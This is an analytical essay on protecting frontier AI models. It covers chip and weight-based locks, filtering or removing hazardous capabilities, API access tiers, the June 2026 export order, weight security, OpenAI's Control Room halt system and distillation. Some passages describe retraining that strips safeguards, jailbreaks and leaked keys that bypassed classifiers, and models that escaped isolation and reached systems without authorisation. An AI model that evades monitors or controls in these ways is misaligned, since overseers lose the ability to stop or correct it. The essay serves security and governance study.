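Supporters of these designs do not promise perfect security. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents firmware controls as a supplement to export rules, one that would leave smugglers with fewer working chips. Ansari argues that for companies and criminal groups, a lock only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance, while for states it should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. Even a state laboratory that could alter one chip would struggle to repeat the work on thousands.

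This argument is stronger for training a model than for running one. Suppose it costs $10,000 to defeat the lock on each chip. Unlocking 100,000 chips for a frontier training run would cost $1 billion and probably take long enough for somebody to notice. But a finished model can run on a single server with eight chips, which would cost $80,000 to unlock. Many thieves could afford that.

The argument also assumes that attackers have to defeat the chips one by one. A stolen licensing key or a serious firmware flaw would remove that obstacle. Petrie notes that a flaw in one signed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners never installed the fix. Evidence of tampering deters only governments that admit inspectors and care about being caught.

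## Experiments with locks built into the model

A chip-based lock cannot protect unencrypted weights once they are on a chip without the lock. Researchers have therefore tried changing the weights themselves, so that a stolen or downloaded copy either works badly without the owner's permission or lacks the model's most dangerous abilities. Anyone who has the weights can retrain them, so most of the experiments measure how much retraining it takes to undo the change.

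### Keys made of weights

Model keying alters a network so that it performs well only when given a secret key. In some schemes, the owner trains the network on inputs scrambled with the key, and users must scramble their inputs the same way. In others, the owner removes or distorts certain weights, and the key contains their positions and correct values.

These locks tend to fail when someone retrains the network for a new task, which companies do routinely. Wang, Ma and colleagues designed AdaLoc to survive such updates (*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, 2025). AdaLoc ranks the neurons in each layer by the size of their weights, removes the top 5 per cent and uses them as the key. To update the model, the owner retrains only the key, so the part a thief might steal never changes.

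The tests covered three image networks and three small language networks, all classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In the main comparison, the researchers locked an image network called ResNet-152 and then updated it to sort small pictures into 100 categories. It was right 88.88 per cent of the time with the key and 1.02 per cent without it, about what guessing would achieve. After the same update, three older schemes were still 76 to 87 per cent accurate without their keys. Authorised users sometimes lost accuracy too. One language network that judged the sentiment of tweets scored 66.2 per cent when updated through its key, against 74.5 per cent with ordinary retraining.

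Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why removing so few weights does so much damage. If the owner removes the largest weights, a fraction α of each of L layers, the main limit on how much the network's output can vary shrinks to at most (1 − α)^L of its former size. For 5 per cent of the weights in 100 layers, that is

(1 − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

A network whose output hardly varies gives nearly the same answer to every question. The proof covers a simpler kind of network than those tested, and it does not establish how hard the damage is to repair. The evidence on repair comes from an experiment in which the attacker had up to a fifth of the training data. Retraining raised accuracy to only 6.1 per cent on the 100-category task, and to 26.6 and 28.3 per cent on two ten-category tasks, where guessing gives 10 per cent. The researchers tried no other kind of repair on AdaLoc. For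 other kinds, including distillation, they relied on an earlier analysis of one of the older schemes.

The researchers warn in a footnote that their "key" is not a cryptographic key. A thief needs the exact key to read an AES-encrypted file, but a thief with a keyed model already has most of the weights in plain form and can replace the missing ones with any that work well enough. The researchers mention an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to reconstruct the missing weights, but a thief could avoid reconstructing them by retraining the model.

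The key is also much larger than an ordinary encryption key. In a model with a trillion weights, a key made of 5 per cent of them would be 50 billion numbers, or about 100 gigabytes at two bytes each, while an AES key takes up at most 32 bytes. AdaLoc assumes that trusted hardware will protect the key, but an owner with such hardware could instead encrypt all the weights, which would be a much stronger lock on a stolen file. The main advantage of keying is that the owner can update a model by sending out only the key.

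### Downloadable models that need permission

OML, the proposal for models that anyone can download but only permitted users can run well, is more ambitious. Cheng and colleagues want every question to require the owner's permission, even when the model runs on the user's own computer. The user would send the owner a short code computed from the question, and the owner would return a token valid only for that question. The model should answer almost as well and almost as fast as the original with the token, and give much worse answers without it.

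They define security through two contests. In both, the attacker has the complete locked model and can obtain a limited number of permitted answers. The attacker wins the first by building a separate model that needs no token and answers a new question nearly as well as the original, and wins the second by forging a token that makes the locked model answer a new question properly. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a small chance of winning either contest.

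An ordinary model wrapped in a signature check would pass the forgery test but fail the other one, because an attacker can delete the check. The check therefore has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model. The proof that this is possible relies on program obfuscation, which is still impractical for language models.

Cheng and colleagues' first working version, OML 1.0, detects misuse but does not prevent it. The owner trains secret question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, into each copy of the model. A company that wants to offer the model to customers signs a licence, deposits money and promises to report every use. Inspectors then pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives the secret answer and the company has not reported that use, the company can lose its deposit. Each company's copy has a different set of fingerprints,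 so the owner can also tell whose copy has leaked.

If a company hides a fraction α of its use, n inspections will catch it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If a company hides 10 per cent, 44 inspections give a 99 per cent chance of catching it, provided the fingerprints still work. One method put about 1,000 fingerprints into a model with seven billion weights with little loss of accuracy, and roughly half or more survived ordinary retraining. If only half worked, inspectors would need about 90 inspections for the same chance. A later method put 24,576 fingerprints into a model of similar size.

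Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that inspectors will miss private use, that the owner cannot take back a copy, and that money cannot make up for the harm in high-risk uses. The threat of losing a deposit may restrain a company that wants to stay in business, but an intelligence agency that stole the model would have no deposit to lose. A fingerprint might help investigators find out who leaked a model used to design a pathogen, but only after the harm was done.

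### Safeguards that retraining undoes

Developers have traditionally guarded against dangerous capabilities by training a finished model to refuse certain requests. A related technique, unlearning, adjusts the weights to suppress knowledge of a subject. Neither has lasted well once someone else has the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps of retraining, often fewer, where each step adjusts the weights using one batch of text. Such quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the model.

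Some researchers have tried to make safeguards tamper-resistant by simulating an attacker's retraining and preparing the model to withstand it. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking at first suppressed dangerous knowledge about as well as their own method. It quickly stopped working when they retrained the model on harmless encyclopaedia articles, so a customer could remove the safeguard by accident.

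Claims that a model resists tampering are hard to compare because each team has chosen its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of tests covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026) tries to explain why defences against malicious retraining still erode as training continues.

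### Training without the dangerous material

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of their language models from the start by filtering out related documents before training. The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter removed any document with at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In the milder version, a small language model rechecked some of the flagged documents. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

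O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version that hid the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

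They then retrained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, across 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood this much better than any of the earlier safeguards in the comparison, and retraining on harmless data did not bring the knowledge back. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They had expected deliberately false biology in the training data to strengthen the effect, but it did not help and often raised the models' scores.

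A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user includes with a question. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences held against the strongest attack in the study. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right documents could read them without the model. That is more reassuring when the useful information is in a single clear document than when it is scattered over hundreds of technical papers and the model is good at putting it together.

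Filtering also depends on correctly labelling an enormous amount of text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was set to catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A developer who wants to keep more harmless biology text has to let more hazardous text through.

### Putting a capability in a removable part

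Developers can instead let the model learn the dangerous subject in a part of the network that they can remove later. Shilov and colleagues reserved some of a model's neurons for biology. Text labelled as biology changed only those neurons, and they trained the model on selected other text with those neurons switched off. Unlabelled text could change the whole network, but most of what the model learned from unlabelled biology text still went into the reserved neurons. The method was therefore less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering was.

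The test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. After its biology neurons were removed, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model in the subject. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million. Models trained on data filtered to exclude biology needed 85 to 92 million, so removing the neurons worked about as well as never teaching the subject.

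*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. After training the model once, a developer could run it with any of the 16 combinations of these modules, whereas filtering would require training a separate model for each.

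They measured what remained of a removed subject by its "compute ratio":

compute ratio = (training an ordinary model needs to predict the subject's text equally well) / (the ordinary model's full training)

When half of the training text was labelled, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Even at 0.60, the model predicted virology text as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models score this high because general knowledge of language helps with every subject. When all of the text was labelled, GRAM and filtering gave similar results in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both removed more of the subject in larger models.

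Filtering and GRAM require training a new model from the beginning. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, worked with finished models, the largest with 35 billion weights. Each layer of these models contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, has four steps:

1. Copy the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most, relative to general text.
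2. Continue training so that hazardous text changes only the copies and general text changes only the original experts.
3. Remove the copies.
4. Apply a light round of unlearning to the remaining experts, which still hold some of the knowledge.

The results for biology in Qwen3.5, the 35-billion-weight model, show what each step contributed. MMLU is a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
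|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Copied experts removed, no unlearning | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Copied experts removed, then unlearning | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same version after general retraining | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| General retraining with the copies in place, then removal | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which the developer finishes its own retraining before removing the experts. The row above it is closer to the position of somebody who downloads the stripped model. In that row, retraining on 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material, brought the hazardous score back to 63.0 per cent. That is almost exactly the score before unlearning, so the retraining seems to have undone step 4 but not the effect of removing the experts. Another of the three models followed the same pattern, and the third recovered less. By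 this reading, the lasting drop on Qwen3.5 was about 20 points, compared with the 51 points that the stripped model had lost at first. An attacker would presumably choose more useful text than general instructions.

The loss of general knowledge was mostly in subjects close to the one removed. Biology and health make up 15 per cent of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the decline across the three models. Removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4, one of the other models, cut its score on a mathematics test from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent, though later retraining recovered most of the loss.

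| Study | Largest model tested | Retraining | Outcome | Cost to ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | 305 million tokens of hazardous biology | Knowledge stayed low | None found in unrelated subjects |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology text, until the model matched an ordinary one | Took 92 million tokens | General learning 6% slower |
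| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | About 0.5 million tokens on each removed subject | About as resistant as filtering | Small |
| Jin and colleagues | 35 billion | 250 million tokens of general instructions | About 60% of the lost score returned | 5.2 points on MMLU before retraining |

### Removing a capability or locking it

If a capability is absent from a model, the developer has no key to store, rotate or revoke, and a thief cannot bribe an employee for a code. But neither terrorists nor vaccine researchers can then use the capability, and much of the knowledge needed to make vaccines is also useful for making biological weapons.

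A developer whose model has removable modules could release a stripped version to the public and keep the full one for approved users, or run one model on its own servers and switch modules on for each customer. Either way, the full model would need encryption, sealed processors or guards, because anyone who stole it would have every module. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of the missing knowledge. Stolen weights would then not contain that knowledge, and the developer could close a user's access to the database.

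The nearest nuclear precedent is Wiesner's plan for crews to keep an essential plug in a safe, away from the weapon. Removing a module from a model gives similar protection, except that a thief with enough text and computing power can train a replacement.

### From small models to frontier systems

Frontier models have far more weights than any model in these experiments. Roland and colleagues' results are encouraging because removal became more thorough as models grew, up to 5 billion weights. Shilov and colleagues also found that less of the restricted subject leaked into the rest of the network as models grew, but their largest model in that test had only 64 million weights. A frontier model might also infer missing facts from the chemistry and biology it retains. Small models cannot do this well enough to test that possibility.

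Frontier developers also train their models much more after the initial stage, to make them follow instructions and solve problems. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. REX gives some reason for concern, because general retraining restored much of what its unlearning step had suppressed.

The experiments mostly measure knowledge of facts or the ability to predict text. A model that fails a biology quiz is probably less useful to someone trying to make a weapon, but the quiz does not test planning or laboratory work. The gap is wider for cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues trained their module on research papers, whereas a frontier model's ability to break into computers depends heavily on general programming skill, which nobody wants to remove. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible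 when a dangerous capability overlaps too much with useful ones.

The attackers also used little data and computing. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the original training, and each attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors. Roland and colleagues say their 0.5 million tokens represent a limited adversary, and expect that even a filtered model would partly recover with much more data or computing. A state that had stolen a frontier model could retrain it for months. Shilov and colleagues' approach is more informative than a fixed limit because they continued until the knowledge had returned, which shows how much training an attack needs.

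A successful attack on a small model proves that the safeguard can fail on that model, but a failed attack may mean only that the attacker lacked time, data or skill. For example, a Sandia engineer defeated a prototype nuclear lock that specialists at the National Security Agency had been unable to defeat.

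## Access controls observed on frontier models

Developers of the strongest models control who may use them mainly through rules on a server, rather than by altering the weights. They keep the weights on machines they own or rent, and customers send questions and receive answers over the internet.

### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against its use for certain hacking tasks. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic supplied it to a much smaller group, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A company that defends a power grid may need a model to find flaws in its software and show how an attacker could use them. The same answers would help an attacker, so Anthropic has to know who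 is using the model.

A customer's program sends each request with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account, and the server looks up which models that account may use. Other programs, called classifiers, can then read the request and the answer. In May 2025, Anthropic said its classifiers monitored inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow class of harmful information. The customer never receives the weights or a key to decrypt them. Anthropic may well encrypt its stored weights, but that encryption would not control which customers can use Fable and which can use Mythos.

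The closest nuclear counterpart is therefore the American custodial officer at a NATO base, who kept the weapon and handed it over only on a valid order. People can get past this kind of lock through deception or by borrowing someone else's credentials. A "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to answer despite its safeguards, is a form of deception.

In the spring of 2026, contractors gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's models without taking any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it,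 which it could not have done if the weights had been stolen. But the access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outsider's tip. The 133 million chats in the article's title were a separate failure on the same platforms. As with the Minuteman panels before 1977, a lock existed but was not being used there.

OpenAI also gives customers different levels of access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, mentions two arrangements for security specialists, GPT 5.5 Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT 5.5 Cyber, and traces the practice to the company's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest hacking abilities to a few selected organisations. RUSI objects that each company sets its own tiers, and asks who chooses the criteria and what an organisation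 can do if it doesn't qualify.

Some models have no outside customers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Rules for customers do not apply to such a model, and its protection depends on the company's staff, buildings and networks.

### The export order of June 2026

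On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show frontier models to the government before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

On 12 June, three days after that release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination or letting any foreign national use them. The rule applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

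His stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would be able to use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used that power before, according to an export control expert cited by Reuters. The other is a regulation under which officials who see an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence can privately tell a company that it needs a licence.

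The immediate cause was an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way around the safeguard against searching for software vulnerabilities. The company replied that the method had turned up only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find, and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. A newspaper reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. These statements do not settle how serious the jailbreak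 was, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to play it down and Kessler had a political reason to defend the order.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide, saying it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Suppose an American bank with 20,000 employees has built Fable 5 into its help desk. Anthropic receives every request from the bank's one account and cannot tell whether an American or a Canadian employee sent it. An internet address shows at best a rough location, not citizenship. A passport would not be enough either, because the export rules do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign. Greenberg Traurig adds that some requests come from automated agents and from tools that pass text along for other people. To apply the order precisely, Anthropic would have needed its customers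 to check everyone who could directly or indirectly cause a request.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. It did not mention Fable 5.

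The government thus restored the version with fewer safeguards first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted the classifiers, whose reported failure had started the dispute. On the same day, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. That model would also go first to a small group of partners whose names the government knew.

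The order reportedly ended on 30 June. S&P Global calls the controls temporary but says only that the department "partially reversed" them after roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations, so some conditions may have lasted beyond June.

Lutnick's order was aimed at individual foreigners, but Anthropic's lock could only distinguish between accounts. An authority can always write a rule that makes finer distinctions than the lock can enforce, and the operator must then either break the rule or shut out people whom the rule allows. Anthropic chose to block everyone, so every American customer also lost access, including the defenders of American networks who used Mythos 5.

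A PAL cannot check nationality either. The United States kept its allies from arming the bombs by choosing who received the code, which was practical because the recipients were few and were soldiers under orders. The letter of 26 June used the same approach. It named organisations and exempted their foreign staff, so nationality no longer had to be checked inside them and the government's rule was coarse enough for the lock to enforce.

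Anthropic could eventually control access more selectively by checking identity documents and giving each user separate credentials. This would exclude some legitimate users who could not or would not prove their status, and it would not stop an approved user from passing answers to somebody else.

### Is access an export?

The order also raised the legal question of whether remote access to a model can count as an export, which matters for any lock on a model that stays on its owner's servers. Export law traditionally concerns things that cross a border or change hands. Someone who uses Fable 5 from Canada gets some of the ability that the weights confer but never possesses the weights.

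Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The essay accepts that giving a foreign employee the weights is probably a release. A customer, however, sees only the model's answers. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

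Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside its controls. All three remain on the department's website. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over such use, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

The department's best reply probably concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. If a foreign laboratory can extract much of a model's ability by asking enough questions, selling answers begins to resemble handing over the technology. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this argument, because it has itself warned that foreign laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares the problem to ordinary software. Computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read, rather than the readable source code that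 programmers write. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to source code with great effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By analogy, access to a model should not count as a release just because someone could slowly extract its abilities.

The analogy is reasonable but not conclusive, because its force depends on how much a distilled copy retains and how much it costs to make one. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that the government might also be able to treat individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop something the regulations already cover. Customers do receive the answers, but in his letter Lutnick named the two models, not particular answers, and did not say which controlled items they would help to develop.

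Even if access is an export, the order may have been too broad. Mayer Brown says the public record gives some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Both legal analyses predate any ruling, and the end of the order may leave the courts with nothing to decide.

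At the July hearing, Congressman Gregory Meeks objected to the government making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told the same committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the voluntary scheme. The practical effect on foreign customers is much the same whoever is right about the law. RUSI points out that allied users learned they could lose a frontier model overnight, and it expects more governments to want their own models.

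### Guarding the weights

Anthropic has the best-known published rule requiring several people to approve access to weights. In May 2025 it announced protections called the ASL-3 Standard (its own label, unrelated to RAND's level 3). The protections it listed include two-party authorisation, controls on the software that staff may run, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

Like the two-man rule for Minuteman crews, this control protects well against one bribed or angry employee, but less well against two colleagues who trust each other or an intruder who has taken over both their computers. Anthropic said its security measures were aimed at non-state attackers.

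The limit on outgoing data would slow a theft down. Suppose a model's weights take up five terabytes, or 4 × 10¹³ bits, and the company allows no more than ten million bits a second to leave. Copying the whole model would then take

4 × 10¹³ / 10⁷ = 4 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 46 days. The figures are invented, but they show why delay is valuable at this stage. An owner who notices the transfer in the second week can still stop it, whereas an owner who notices a finished theft cannot.

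On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was "even fully" at level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups but not states.

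Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic's objection has some merit, because an outside reviewer cannot easily tell whether employees obey a two-party rule or how quickly the company would notice a slow transfer. But the reviewer could just as easily miss a weakness as a strength, so the objection lowers confidence in the rating without justifying a higher one.

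Anthropic's own admission is better evidence, because the company had no reason to exaggerate its weakness. Faisal reports that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, called the company's security insufficient for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. The report said its safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer did better. This confirms that Anthropic is short of level 4 and is consistent with a rating slightly below level 3, since RAND expects a company at level 3 to withstand some insiders.

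RAND does not call for confidential computing until level 4, so outsiders cannot infer from a rating near level 3 that this technology protects the most valuable models today.

In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports Rosen as saying that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow work on new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

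AI labs have begun to spend more on guarding against threats from people. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and screens off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people seeking jobs under false identities had already targeted it, and warned that states might pressure employees after they joined.

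### OpenAI's central halt

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a different kind of control, which determines from moment to moment whether a model may keep running. A central system tracks the jobs on OpenAI's research computers, including training, testing and data processing, and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a training job. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If they find a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests computing power to produce more text, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. There is a delay before the refusal because the software keeps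 a temporary record of recent permissions to avoid checking every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

Each job has something like the offline licences proposed for AI chips, but its permission lasts seconds instead of weeks. In 35 seconds, a model writing 100 tokens a second could produce another 3,500 tokens, enough for a short program, and a thousand copies could together produce 3.5 million. The halt cannot undo anything a model has already done on another computer.

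If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. OpenAI can choose "never" over "always" here because a research job can wait. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models but not its public services, where the company says it has other ways to withdraw a model. Customers would notice at once if a fault in a safety system shut down the public services.

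OpenAI also trains these models without an internet connection and automatically stops any job in which a model reaches the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A locked model may act against its lock. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got around the controls isolating them and broke into parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

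Control Room works only on machines connected to it, so it could not stop a thief from running a stolen model elsewhere. Control Room also gives no power to anyone outside the company, since OpenAI decides when to use it.

### Thefts that stay secret

Almost everything known about these controls comes from the companies, from officials arguing for a position, or from failures that somebody chose to reveal. In September 2026 Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The public heard about it because the work was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) puts the size of the team at three. If three people could get in, a state agency presumably could too, and would not report it. We cannot tell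 from the break-in how many further barriers protected the weights.

Companies sometimes infer too much from silence. In 2024 the consultants Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) about a security official at a leading laboratory who was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the laboratory's own had appeared in China. The story is second-hand, but the mistake is worth working through. Suppose the official had begun by thinking there was a 30 per cent chance that a state had stolen the model, and that such a state would publish a recognisable copy one time in ten. After seeing no copy, the chance should be

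(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28

The silence should have lowered the estimate by only two percentage points, because a state that wanted the model for its own hackers would have good reason to keep it private.

Observed failures are much more informative. They show that a particular route was open, and sometimes how long the owner took to notice. Their number is harder to interpret, because a company that looks carefully and publishes what it finds will appear to have more failures than one that does neither. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfigured test environment.

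Inspectors with access to a company's internal records could do better than outside reviewers. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its assessments, but *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company cannot publish all the underlying material because some of it would help attackers or competitors. If such evaluators also examine the security of the weights, they could check whether staff follow the two-party rule and whether anyone has tested the limits on outgoing data, but they could not rule out a theft that left no trace in the records.

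## How capabilities spread without the locked weights

Even if a developer had a perfect lock and nobody could read its model's weights without permission, other people could still build a model that did the same things. They could train it on the answers the developer sells, or catch up through their own research, perhaps with help from the developer's former employees. If they then published their model's weights, the original lock would no longer keep the capability from anyone.

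Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but somebody posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked a compressed version of an older model from the French company Mistral. Neither leak matters much in practice today, because developers now publish far stronger models themselves. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key open-weight releases between January and October 2026: GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3 from its rival Moonshot AI.

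### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and adjusts a weaker model until it tends to answer the same way. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Encryption and sealed chips do not prevent distillation, because a paying customer has to receive readable answers.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests across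 different accounts and platforms, which would defeat a limit on any single account. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to how the companies used it.

When the White House made the charge in an April memorandum, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond when a journalist asked about this in June (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). GPT-5.5 had come out in April, so if the researchers were right, the copying took about two months.

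Request logs can reveal that somebody is collecting answers in bulk, but not how much of a finished model's ability came from those answers. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the answers. DeepSeek published a comparison of this kind in January 2025, using its own R1 model as the source. A model with 32 billion weights, trained on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce, solved 72.6 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek trained the smaller model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47.0 per cent.

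By that measure, distillation closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the two. But the test covered only mathematics, and DeepSeek could train on R1's full written reasoning. American developers usually hide most of their models' reasoning from customers, so an outsider has less to copy.

The reported quantities also suggest that distillation supplements ordinary training rather than replacing it. Developers first train a large model on more than ten trillion tokens of text. Ten billion tokens of another model's answers would be less than a thousandth of that, but they could still teach the model a good deal about solving problems and using tools. At $25 per million tokens, they would cost only $250,000.

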